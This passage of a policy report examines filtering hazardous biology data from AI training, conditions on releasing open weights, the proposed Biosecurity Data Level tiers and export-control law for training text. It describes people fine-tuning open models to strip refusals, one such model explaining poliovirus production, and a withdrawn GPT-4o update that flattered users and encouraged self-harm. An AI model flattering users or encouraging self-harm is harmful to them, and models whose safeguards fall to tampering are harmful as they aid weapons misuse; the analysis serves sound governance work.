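A provider could respond that the evidence is too preliminary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, best practices for technical safeguards are not yet established, and developers' approaches vary widely. This is a strong argument against the claim that filtering is already best practice, but a weaker one under the Code. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, where evidence is nearly always preliminary, so uncertainty alone doesn't exclude filtering.

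The uncertainty matters more when a provider has to show that its safeguards are good enough. The 2026 edition warns that it is still hard to test reliably whether safeguards withstand attack. A provider that filtered its data could not use the report to prove that its model was safe to release, and the AI Office could not use it to prove that an unfiltered model was unsafe. Both would need tests of the model itself.

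For biology, the assessments justify asking a provider of open-weight models whether it considered filtering, what it tested and why it chose another approach, but they don't justify treating the absence of a filter as a breach. There is less justification for asking these questions about cyberattacks, because the evidence that filtering works is much weaker.

That could change quickly for biology if a large developer published a comparison of filtered and unfiltered models at full scale. If the filtered model withstood determined attempts to retrain it and remained useful to medical researchers, a competitor releasing the weights of a similar model would find it much harder to justify not filtering. A poor result would be just as useful to regulators, who could then stop expecting filtering and focus on other safeguards.

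## Proposals to make filtering a condition of releasing model weights

Making filtering a condition of release would go further than expecting it, because a developer that had not filtered its training data could not lawfully publish the model's weights. Supporters of such a rule usually begin with the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Many organisations accept this, but most of them propose testing the finished model and letting the developer choose its safeguards.

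### The argument and its gaps

The argument has four steps:

1. A developer cannot take back weights it has published.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove safeguards that the developer added after pretraining.
3. Filtering is harder to undo than those safeguards.
4. A developer should therefore filter out hazardous data before it releases the weights.

The claim that releasing weights is irreversible is the best supported. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outside evaluation found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, in the same way. Taking down the official copy would have made the model harder to find, but existing copies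 would all still have worked.

There is also plenty of evidence that users can remove safeguards added later. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable them. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and got an answer. The test shows that the refusals were gone, but not that the answer would have worked in a laboratory.

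The evidence that filtering lasts longer is good, but it comes mainly from biology text and fairly small language models. In protein models, fine-tuning easily undid the filtering. *Open Technical Problems* also cites a 2025 experiment by Wallace and colleagues in which filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, and suggests that results may depend on how a developer implements the filter.

Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a safeguard can be more durable than the alternatives and still be too weak. For the conclusion to hold, filtering would also have to leave attackers substantially worse off, which depends on how hard the missing text is to find, and that benefit would have to outweigh the loss to vaccine researchers and other legitimate users. Both conditions are plausible for specialist knowledge of pathogens but doubtful for hacking.

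It is easier to defend the narrower conclusion that developers should keep a dangerous model's weights private unless they build in a safeguard that survives release. Filtering is one possible safeguard of this kind.

### Who proposes what

*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents perform biological tasks, cites a 2024 proposal by Carter and colleagues that comes close to requiring filtering. The proposal would leave especially dual-use capabilities out of the next generation of widely available models, particularly open-weight ones, and give accredited researchers access after identity checks. A developer of an open-weight model could hardly do this without filtering or an equally durable method, but it could choose which to use.

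*ABC-Bench* suggests extending the idea to what agents can do. Developers would limit everyone's access to help with evading DNA suppliers' checks, while vetted users could still get help with designing DNA fragments and running laboratory robots. The paper lists several possible safeguards, including "dataset excision", unlearning and testing before release.

The researchers who produced the best evidence for filtering ask for less than a requirement to filter. O'Brien and colleagues call filtering "a useful component of risk management strategies" and say that open-weight models may also need monitoring and safeguards outside the model. *Open Technical Problems*, which has the same two lead authors, leaves governance out of its scope and calls for more research. Kim wants "more funding for pretraining-stage safety research" and a serious policy discussion about when developers should release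 weights.

Kim is more willing to restrict models in later work, but most of the American policy options in The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* would apply only if the government concluded that open-weight models posed an unacceptable risk. Kim hopes that safeguards will improve enough to make all of the options unnecessary.

Not all biosecurity organisations agree that filtering is the right tool. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, says that developers of biological design tools can consider filtering, but calls it "a much less effective risk mitigation strategy", especially for models with open weights. Rivera would rather have government agencies define the capabilities that worry them and set thresholds for further review.

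The largest group of proposals would require evidence of safety without specifying how developers must achieve it. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes opening models "only when there is credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". Verified researchers could get access to models that exceeded set risk thresholds but had clear scientific value. The report's section on technical safeguards covers unlearning, training models to resist tampering, and encrypting parts of a model, but not filtering. The omission may be due to timing, since the report uses figures from July 2025 and *Deep Ignorance* came out in August.

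Anthropic takes a similar position. In July 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing". He opposed a ban on open-weight models and said that whether their risks can be mitigated "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, with evaluations that a model must pass before deployment.

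A good technical reason not to require filtering by name is that such a law could exclude other methods even if they worked better. Amodei mentions Anthropic's work with the company AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of a model, which the developer can delete before release. One training run can then produce a full version for trusted users and a reduced version for everyone else.

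### How a condition would work

None of these proposals sets out a complete filtering condition, but together they cover most of what one would need.

A law has to define which models need permission. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Compute is easy to count, but Rivera calls it a poor proxy for risk because a specialised model can be very capable with little training. A capability threshold is closer to the danger but needs a reliable test. A law could also cover every model trained on a particular kind of data, such as virus sequences.

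Capability thresholds have the same timing problem as the EU's Code of Practice, because the test comes after pretraining, when it is too late to filter the data. The law could require developers to declare before pretraining that they intend to publish the weights. A regulator could then use test results from the developer's previous model to decide whether the new one is likely to need its training data filtered.

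If each developer wrote its own list of hazardous data, a careless developer could make its list very short. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends a deliberative process for deciding which biological data are most open to misuse, instead of relying on developers to decide separately. The Centre for Future Generations suggests pairing AI safety institutes with security agencies, which could use classified information to shape evaluations. The institutes would then turn sensitive findings into guidance for regulators and other countries without exposing the details. A hazard list could work the same way, with broad categories made public and the details shared only with developers that need them. Whoever maintains the list would also have to date each version, because otherwise an addition could force a developer to retrain a finished model.

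As evidence, a developer would describe its filter, report how much data it removed and submit the results of attacks on the finished model. The regulator would need to specify the attacker's resources in advance, for example $10,000 of computing power, any published paper and a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues warn that such tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, because someone may find a better attack. Under Anthropic's framework, independent evaluators would examine the developer's unredacted risk reports. The framework also suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random, so that developers can't pick a lenient one.

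According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the MONITOR Act, the US Senate bill that would require approval before release, would have independent organisations do the testing. Anthropic's framework offers lighter options. For example, an agency might act only on listed violations, such as an inadequate evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and might have to go to court for a remedy.

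Those limits protect developers from an overbearing regulator, but some of the framework's remedies suit closed models better. An order to restrict access to a model already in use achieves little once people have downloaded the weights. For open weights, the agency would have to decide before release, ideally by a fixed deadline so that it couldn't block a model by failing to act. The framework's risk assessments also include "active safeguards", but for an open-weight model the agency should count only those that would still work when other people run the model on their own computers.

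Open-weight models are often modified many times in several countries, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a harm. A hosting site could recognise an exact copy of an approved model by its digital fingerprint. But the fingerprint changes both when someone compresses the model to run on a laptop, which adds no knowledge, and when someone briefly fine-tunes it on virology papers, which could restore much of what the filter removed.

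A law that makes filtering a condition of release could let most modified versions rely on the original approval and require a new test when someone trains the model on a subject from the hazard list. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives makes a similar distinction, requiring a public report with each new frontier model and each "substantial modification", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Hobbyists who ignored a retesting rule would be hard to catch, so enforcement would fall mainly on hosting sites.

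### Two models under the same rule

Suppose a company plans to release a general language model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. A university laboratory plans to release a protein model the size of the largest one Maiwald and colleagues trained, with 3 billion parameters and 315 billion training tokens. The table below shows compute estimates based on these figures. Which model needs permission depends on the trigger chosen.

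| Trigger | General model | Protein model |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | Exempt, at 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Exempt, at about 5.7 × 10²¹ |
| Dangerous capability | Covered if it gives enough help with weapons | Covered if regulators can agree on a test |
| Training on virus sequences | Probably exempt | Covered |

Both models fall below the compute threshold, the protein model by a factor of nearly 1,800. To cover both, a rule would need to apply to general models based on their capabilities and to biological models based on their training data.

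Tests of the company's previous model showed that it could help a novice fix a failed virology experiment. The company therefore declares its plans before training, gets the confidential part of the hazard list and filters its corpus. To show the filter's effect, it would ideally train the same model again on unfiltered data, but that would double its computing bill. It could instead train two models with 3 billion parameters, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, using 1.5 trillion tokens each. This would add about 2% to the bill, but the comparison would be less convincing because filtering has had larger effects on larger models.

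The evaluators then attack the full-size model with the agreed budget. If the model stays below the capability threshold, the agency approves the release. If it crosses the threshold when it can search published papers, it is still dangerous even though the company filtered as required. A rule based on the test result would block its release, but a rule that only required filtering would allow it.

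The protein model shows the same problem more clearly. The laboratory removes all viral proteins from the training data, but the evaluators restore nearly all of the lost ability with few resources by fine-tuning the model on public virus sequences. The laboratory would comply with a rule that required filtering, even though the filtering added little safety. It would fail a rule that required durable protection if regulators considered the restored ability dangerous.

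Regulators might not even agree on that. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) noted that biological models had no evaluation framework comparable to those for language models, and introduced one to help fill the gap. The laboratory could offer the model through a controlled interface instead, but Rivera says the academic groups that build many of these tools could not afford to do so. Rivera also reports that several protein designers think the real hazard arises only when someone physically makes a design. For this model, checking orders for synthetic DNA would probably do more good than filtering.

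### Replies from advocates of open models

In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models, after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese ones. PPC Land counted 77 signatories. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and that Anthropic did not sign. The letter opposed broad restrictions on open models, so its arguments apply only partly to a filtering condition, which would still let developers publish their weights.

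A common objection to release conditions is that one more model adds little risk when a comparable one is already public (the marginal-risk argument). This is a strong argument about any single release, but it depends on what the new model is compared with. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) asked the US government to consider the risks that future open models would add to those of the internet and existing biology software. By that standard, a dangerous model isn't acceptable just because a competitor has already released another one.

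A regulator could exempt models from the filtering condition if tests show they are no more dangerous than those already available. The condition would then apply mainly to the most capable open models, where filtering could still make a difference. However, a single unfiltered release at that level would exempt every similar model that came after it.

Advocates also point to releases from other countries. PPC Land reports the letter's warning that restrictions could push innovation overseas, and MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that people share published weights worldwide "in minutes". MacCarthy replies that most people download models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach the companies behind both. The government could also make compliance a condition of offering any model in the United States, which would put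 some pressure on foreign developers.

This would probably keep a banned model away from most businesses and casual users. It would do much less to stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy from anywhere. MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach offshore facilities and proposes cooperation with China. Amodei also thinks testing would have to be global to work, and argues that China has its own interest in preventing biological attacks. Until there is an international agreement, a national condition would mostly improve the models that domestic developers release.

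The letter's third argument, by Amodei's account, is that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The point about safeguard research is a good one. *Open Technical Problems* notes that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so that others could study filtering, though they withheld the data they had removed.

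Amodei doubts the argument about defenders, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Defenders are better placed in cybersecurity, because a company can fix a flaw soon after a model finds it. Filtering also seems less effective for hacking than for biology, so a condition limited to biology would avoid the cases where the argument about defenders is strongest. Vaccine researchers would still lose some useful help, unless they could get an unfiltered model through vetted access.

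Some critics suspect that closed-model companies have commercial motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) says these companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's testing proposal defensible in principle, but notes that a well-funded laboratory can absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt such teams. Its compute threshold would also exempt both models in the example above, regardless of their capabilities.

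## Proposals to restrict pathogen data before it reaches training sets

Filtering a biological model's training data achieves little if anyone can download the excluded data and train the model on it. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to control a narrow class of new virus data before developers or attackers can get it. No government appears to have adopted such a system, and the United States has put more effort into making biological data easier to train on.

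### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues set out the Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) framework in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, posted in February 2026. A related policy article appeared in *Science* the same month. The name imitates the biosafety levels that laboratories use when handling germs, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated.

The tiers depend on what a model could learn from the data. Bloomfield and colleagues worry most about functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus does, such as how tightly a mutated protein binds to human cells or how well it escapes antibodies. They argue that these properties are hard to predict from a genome alone, because cells and organisms are complex and noisy. Plain sequences therefore fall in the lowest restricted tier, below functional data.

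| Tier | Data covered | What a model could learn | Access controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | Nothing of particular concern | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences, protein sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | The general make-up of these viruses | Managed access, with download logs and limits, a record of the user's purpose, and checks for unusual behaviour |
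| BDL-2 | Functional data on virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | How viruses jump between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | As above, plus accredited identity, hardware security keys and watermarked data |
| BDL-3 | Functional data on virus families likely to infect humans, including animal experiments and transmission rates of variants | What makes a virus spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | As above, plus approval of the use and work inside a secure environment |
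| BDL-4 | Functional data on variants with enhanced abilities, from families that could cause human pandemics | How to make a virus more dangerous than its known natural forms | As above, plus pre-screening, facial recognition and records of where data came from |

The secure environment at the top two tiers is a "trusted research environment". Researchers send their code to a protected computer that holds the data, and only checked results leave. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. A developer could train a model inside such an environment, but if the training data were highly hazardous, Bloomfield and colleagues would bar the export of raw weights, which would rule out an open-weight release.

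The top tiers also depend on technology that isn't ready. Watermarks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and hiding sensitive data from the researchers who work with it may be impossible. Existing trusted research environments have not hosted large AI training runs, which would need a lot of secure computing power.

The restricted tiers list only virus data, so data on bacteria and toxins would stay open. They also cover datasets rather than journal articles or laboratory protocols. In Axios's *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, one of the framework's lead authors, said the concern isn't off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of general language models would still have to decide whether to filter their training text.

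### Why existing data would stay open

The proposed rules would apply only to new data. GenBank and UniProt, two of the main sequence databases, are mostly open to everyone, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) also conclude that controls on powerful new datasets need to be in place before the data spread.

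Restrictions make more sense for functional data than for sequences. One more genome from a well-studied virus adds little to a large public collection, so restricting it would offer little protection. Functional data are scarcer, and *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) describes this scarcity as a current barrier to more capable models. A large new set of measurements could therefore improve a model considerably, and if it were restricted, an attacker would have no public copy to use instead.

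Source controls could also make it safer to publish a model's weights. If attackers can't get the data they need to restore a missing capability, a filtered model should stay limited for longer. Bloomfield and colleagues hope this would help open-source development.

The tiers might be useful even without access controls, because filtering rules have lacked a shared definition of hazardous data and BDL labels would provide one for part of biology. Pannu told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some make their best guess and leave out viruses. If each new dataset had a BDL label, developers could exclude everything above a certain tier, and regulators could check that they had done so.

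### Who would classify new data

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would turn the tiers into objective rules specifying the virus families, the characteristics under study and the amount of data.

Suppose a laboratory plans to measure how thousands of mutations in an influenza protein affect its ability to escape antibodies. The lead scientist would classify the data before collecting them, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would then review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The board itself would review the most worrying types of experiment, and the scientist could appeal to an independent body.

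The influenza data would clearly belong in one of the top two tiers, BDL-3 or BDL-4, but which one is harder to determine because both list functional measurements of immune evasion. The definition of BDL-4 refers to variants that evade immunity better than known natural strains, and the laboratory may not know whether it has any until it finishes the experiment.

The rules would bind all scientists, including those with private funding. Many older American research rules apply only to institutions that take government money. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, write a first version for its own grantees if Congress moves too slowly.

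### The evidence that withholding data works

The framework's main evidence comes from two models whose developers left out virus data. ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its training data excluded viral proteins. Evo 2 performed poorly at predicting the fitness of human viruses, but fine-tuning it on the kind of data its developers had left out improved its predictions of which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

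Bloomfield and colleagues describe these results without giving figures. Maiwald, who also worked on the framework, led the protein experiments that measured the effect. The loss in those experiments varied widely between virus families.

These experiments mostly support the idea that virus data matter, but the developers withheld only viral sequences and proteins, which belong in BDL-1, the tier with the lightest controls. The experiments don't show how much a model loses without the functional data in BDL-2 to BDL-4, so the case for the strictest controls rests on a plausible biological argument rather than a direct test.

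Another of Maiwald's results poses a problem for the framework. A filtered model recovered much of its lost ability from measurements of non-viral proteins, which the framework would class as BDL-0 and leave open to anyone. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports a similar doubt among some experts, who note that biological design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge assuming that a model's abilities closely follow the content of its training data. They also note that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and say the tiers would need revision if models can generalise well enough from such data. They present the tiers as hypotheses for further testing, which seems right.

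According to the paper, researchers endorsed data controls in general at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Axios described this as more than 100 researchers endorsing the framework itself. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* says that each statement accepted at the conference had the support of at least 10% of attendees.

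### The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's advice

In September 2025 the Engineering Biology Research Consortium published recommendations that favour access controls over filtering, but put more weight on making data available. Rivera argues that biological design tools already have relatively little data to learn from, and therefore recommends that the US government fund central, well-documented datasets for developers and put tiered controls on the riskiest ones. Rivera also recommends that developers filter where appropriate, but not treat filtering as a primary safeguard.

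Rivera's preferred model is NIH's All of Us programme, which links volunteers' genomes to their medical histories. Before a researcher can use the more detailed data, their institution must sign a contract taking responsibility for its users, and the researcher must complete training, pass a test and agree to a code of conduct. The researcher must describe each new project in writing but applies for access only once. Rivera calls this a "passport" and recommends it for NAIRR Secure, the part of a federal research computing programme that handles sensitive data.

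A passport would be quicker than BDL-3, which requires approval of the use as well as the user, but it would give officials less chance to stop a trusted researcher from starting a dangerous project. That tradeoff is probably reasonable for most virus data, though less so for measurements of enhanced variants.

### Government responses up to late 2026

The United States has no government-wide system for judging the dual-use risks of biological training data, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. They recommend standard national risk tiers, a central office for biological data and a fast route for accredited researchers. They would also require developers of frontier models to disclose which categories of biological data they used. In June 2026, members of both chambers of Congress introduced legislation to designate biological data a strategic national resource.

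The Genesis Mission, the largest federal programme in this area, aims to train scientific AI models on federal datasets. President Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) makes biotechnology one of the programme's priority fields. The Department of Energy must provide secure access to "appropriate" datasets, following existing rules on classification, privacy and intellectual property, and vet outside users to the highest standards.

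The order has no separate tier for pathogen data. New measurements of how a virus escapes antibodies would usually be neither classified nor personal, so the secrecy and privacy rules wouldn't restrict them. The department could still decide that such a dataset wasn't appropriate. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that the order leaves open who can use the platform and how officials will vet them.

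Genesis could nevertheless make source controls more practical. The department already has supercomputers and experience with sensitive research, and the order requires it to write standard data-use agreements. A trusted research environment for BDL-3 and BDL-4 data would need all of these.

NIH runs the biomedical part of the programme, which aims to double the pace of biomedical innovation within five to ten years, according to NIH's *Bio Genesis Mission*. In October, NIH (2026) announced that it was working with the Department of Energy and the research organisation Biohub to prepare data for AI models of human biology. NIH (2025) sought comment on a proposed policy for controlled-access data. The policy is meant to protect the privacy of research participants, so it would not cover most pathogen data.

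Restricting experiments may have more effect than restricting data, because experiments that are never done produce no results to restrict. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced an explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Such experiments are an obvious source of BDL-4 data.

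The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would set up an advisory group to monitor biological AI models, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. They say the draft also includes checks on buyers of synthetic DNA, but they mention no access tiers for training data.

### Objections and replies

Access controls would slow some research, and delays would do the most harm at the start of an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic, applies the framework to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Within weeks, well before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus bound to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the data to design vaccines. Much of that functional data would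 probably have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

The framework would lift restrictions for a significant outbreak. In January 2020, however, an expert panel would have had to make that decision before anyone knew how far COVID-19 would spread. The blog post, which otherwise supports the framework, calls for exceptions that don't depend on slow deliberation. One option would be to lift the controls automatically once a health authority confirmed that a new virus was spreading between people. But the data released would stay public after the outbreak, and they would describe a virus known to be capable of causing a pandemic.

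An outbreak exception also wouldn't help with routine monitoring. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* notes that the World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for tracking endemic diseases as well as epidemics. New genomes of endemic viruses would fall under BDL-1. Since these add little to what is already public, dropping that tier would remove much of the system's burden while keeping most of its benefit.

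Unequal access is harder to fix. Rivera warns that well-funded researchers could get around restrictions by producing their own data or obtaining privileged access. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that legitimate researchers would keep regulated access, and that Congress should fund a shared secure platform for small laboratories. The platform would help American universities, but Bloomfield and colleagues don't explain how a laboratory in a poorer country would qualify. Scientists there could have to apply to a foreign institution for data on a virus circulating locally.

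The system also needs other countries to take part, because one public copy anywhere would defeat it. Bloomfield and colleagues expect governments to agree on basic rules, since none would benefit from the spread of these capabilities, and cite the Human Genome Project as an example of cooperation. However, that project was an agreement to share data, which is easier to keep than an agreement to withhold it.

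A cautious committee might put harmless data in a restricted tier, while a scientist who wants to publish has a reason to choose a low one. NIH's committees for human genetic data have sometimes taken months over requests, and scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions that were hard to appeal. The proposed deadlines and appeals are a response to these problems.

Clear rules would help more, but the framework doesn't have them yet. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, a standard they consider too vague. But they use the same phrase in their own tier definitions and leave it to the board to replace it with something more precise.

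Someone who can't get restricted data could repeat the experiment that produced them. Pannu and colleagues respond that biological data are relatively expensive and take expertise to produce, whereas AI tools are increasingly easy to get. This argument works for an attacker with a computer and no laboratory, but not for a government weapons programme. It may also weaken over time, because they report that AI and remotely operated "cloud labs" are taking over a growing share of the laboratory work involved in producing data.

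## Secrecy and export-control law applied to training text

Access controls on new pathogen data are still a proposal, but American and European law already restricts some other weapons-relevant information. None of the laws below requires AI developers to filter training data. A few could make it unlawful to share certain documents, or a model that reproduces them, which gives developers a reason to exclude those documents from training. These laws do not cover most published science, including most of what a biology filter removes.

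### Restricted Data

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the broadest of these laws. It defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

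Restricted Data is "born secret". It is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a government document, whereas other government secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work. In 2001 the Department of Energy also declared parts of SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium, to be Restricted Data.

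Holding Restricted Data is not automatically a crime under the Atomic Energy Act. A person who communicates it commits an offence if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or have reason to believe that someone will use the data that way. Acquiring it is an offence only if the person actually has that intent, so a developer whose crawler picked up Restricted Data by accident would probably commit no offence by collecting it. The risk begins when the developer shares the document or a model that can reproduce it. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

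Developers have no good way to tell which documents the law covers. The government's detailed classification guides are often classified themselves, and the Department of Energy's policy is not to comment on whether information already in public is classified. According to FAS's *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*, "Formerly Restricted Data", which mostly concerns the use of nuclear weapons, is still classified despite its name. A filter that took the label to mean "declassified" would wrongly keep these documents.

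### The *Progressive* case

Only one court has directly considered whether the government can stop someone from publishing born-secret information. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland used interviews and public sources to prepare an article on the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it explained concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together. A federal judge in Wisconsin agreed and issued a preliminary injunction. A newspaper then published similar information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court could rule. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that the decision does not bind other courts.

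The government's argument fits AI models well, because they are good at combining scattered facts. Zhang and Henderson think that a model that puts public facts together into a weapon design could be communicating Restricted Data. They suggest that an open-weight model could be born secret if people can retrieve the information from its weights. For a closed model whose developer can block the information, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

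They also argue that a developer's own warnings about CBRN risks could help show that it had "reason to believe" the information would do harm. This is plausible, but the magazine's editors knew what Morland's article said, whereas a developer may know only that its model is good at physics. A prosecutor would have to show that people could get the information out of the model, that it was accurate enough to be Restricted Data, and that the developer had some reason to expect this.

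### Published material under American export rules

Two sets of US export rules cover information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which deal mainly with dual-use items. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which deal with military items.

The EAR control "technology", meaning information for developing, producing or using an item. The controls generally apply only to technology "required" for a listed item, which is roughly the information responsible for the item's controlled performance. The ITAR control "technical data", which covers information required to design, make, operate or repair weapons and other defence articles. They exclude general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

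Both sets of rules also exclude most public material. Under the EAR, unclassified technology is "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example in a library or on an open website. Fundamental research that scientists intend to publish is also outside the rules. The ITAR have a narrower list of ways for information to enter the public domain, including sale in bookshops, patents, open conferences and release with government approval. The State Department has taken the position that people need permission to put controlled technical data online, so posting a missile drawing would not by itself remove it from control.

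The government can narrow the exclusion for published material. Since 2020 the EAR have controlled certain files that machines use to make firearms, even when the files have been posted online. The Commerce Department could try to treat a small class of published weapons data the same way. That would restrict who could post or send the data, but it would not by itself require a developer to delete it from a corpus.

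### Employees from other countries

If a developer releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the "deemed export" rule counts this as an export to that person's country. Under the EAR, that means the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while under the ITAR it means every country where the person has held citizenship. U.S. permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

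How export controls apply to a training corpus depends largely on what counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau explained that theoretical access is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A foreign engineer who runs software over billions of documents has probably received nothing controlled, but one who opens a controlled manual to label it for a classifier probably has. Building a filter can therefore create an export problem that a developer would avoid by never looking at its data, at least until it released the model.

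### The EU dual-use regulation

EU Regulation 2021/821 requires authorisation to export listed dual-use items, including technology. Sending technology electronically or making it available online to people outside the EU counts as an export. The regulation excludes basic scientific research and information in the public domain, and copyright restrictions do not take a document out of the public domain.

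The EU has no general deemed-export rule, so a developer in Paris can usually show controlled data to an American colleague in the same office, but may need authorisation to send it to that colleague in New York. A separate rule on technical assistance can cover help given to a visitor from outside the EU if the developer knows or has been told that the help relates to weapons of mass destruction. Classified information and military technology fall mainly under national law.

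In 2012 the Dutch government applied export controls to unpublished research when it told the virologist Ron Fouchier to get a licence before sending a paper on bird flu transmission to an American journal. Fouchier applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court later sided with the government, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether such research needs a licence. The government's claim concerned the unpublished manuscript, and any developer could put the paper in a training corpus once it was published.

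### How the rules apply to four cases

| Case | Does a duty arise? | On whom | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfully published paper | Almost never, though nuclear weapons data may be an exception | Sometimes the author, before publication | Whether a government could restrict training on published work |
| Leaked classified file found by a crawler | No clear duty to search for it; possibly a duty to hand it over and not share it once recognised | The developer, with stricter duties for government contractors | Whether training on the file counts as keeping or communicating it |
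| Licensed proprietary technical data | Yes, if the data are controlled: prevent unauthorised exports | The supplier and the developer | Whether the trained weights contain controlled data |
| Model that combines public facts | Possibly, for nuclear weapons; doubtful elsewhere | Whoever releases the model or provides its answers | Almost everything |

Published papers are by far the most common case. A developer that trains on a virology article from an open journal does not break secrecy or export-control law, so any biology filter it uses is a voluntary safety measure. Nuclear weapons information is different because publication does not declassify Restricted Data, as the case against *The Progressive* illustrates.

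A leaked classified file stays classified after it appears online, and the EAR's exclusion for published technology covers only unclassified material. Under the Espionage Act, a person with unauthorised possession of national defence documents can commit a crime by wilfully keeping them and failing to return them to the proper official. The wilfulness requirement protects a developer that doesn't know such a file is among its billions of documents. But developers have a reason not to search their corpus for classification markings, because doing so could give them the knowledge that triggers the duty to return the file.

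A prosecution still seems unlikely. Mark and Scher report that officials often deal with leaks privately because a trial could reveal more secrets, and that prosecutors tend to target the people who leaked. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court also protected people who disclosed an illegally recorded call on a matter of public concern but had not taken part in recording it. That ruling would help a newspaper more than a developer who had copied a weapons file along with its other training data. If the developer discovered the file after training, it could delete its copy, but no court has decided whether it would also have to do something about the model.

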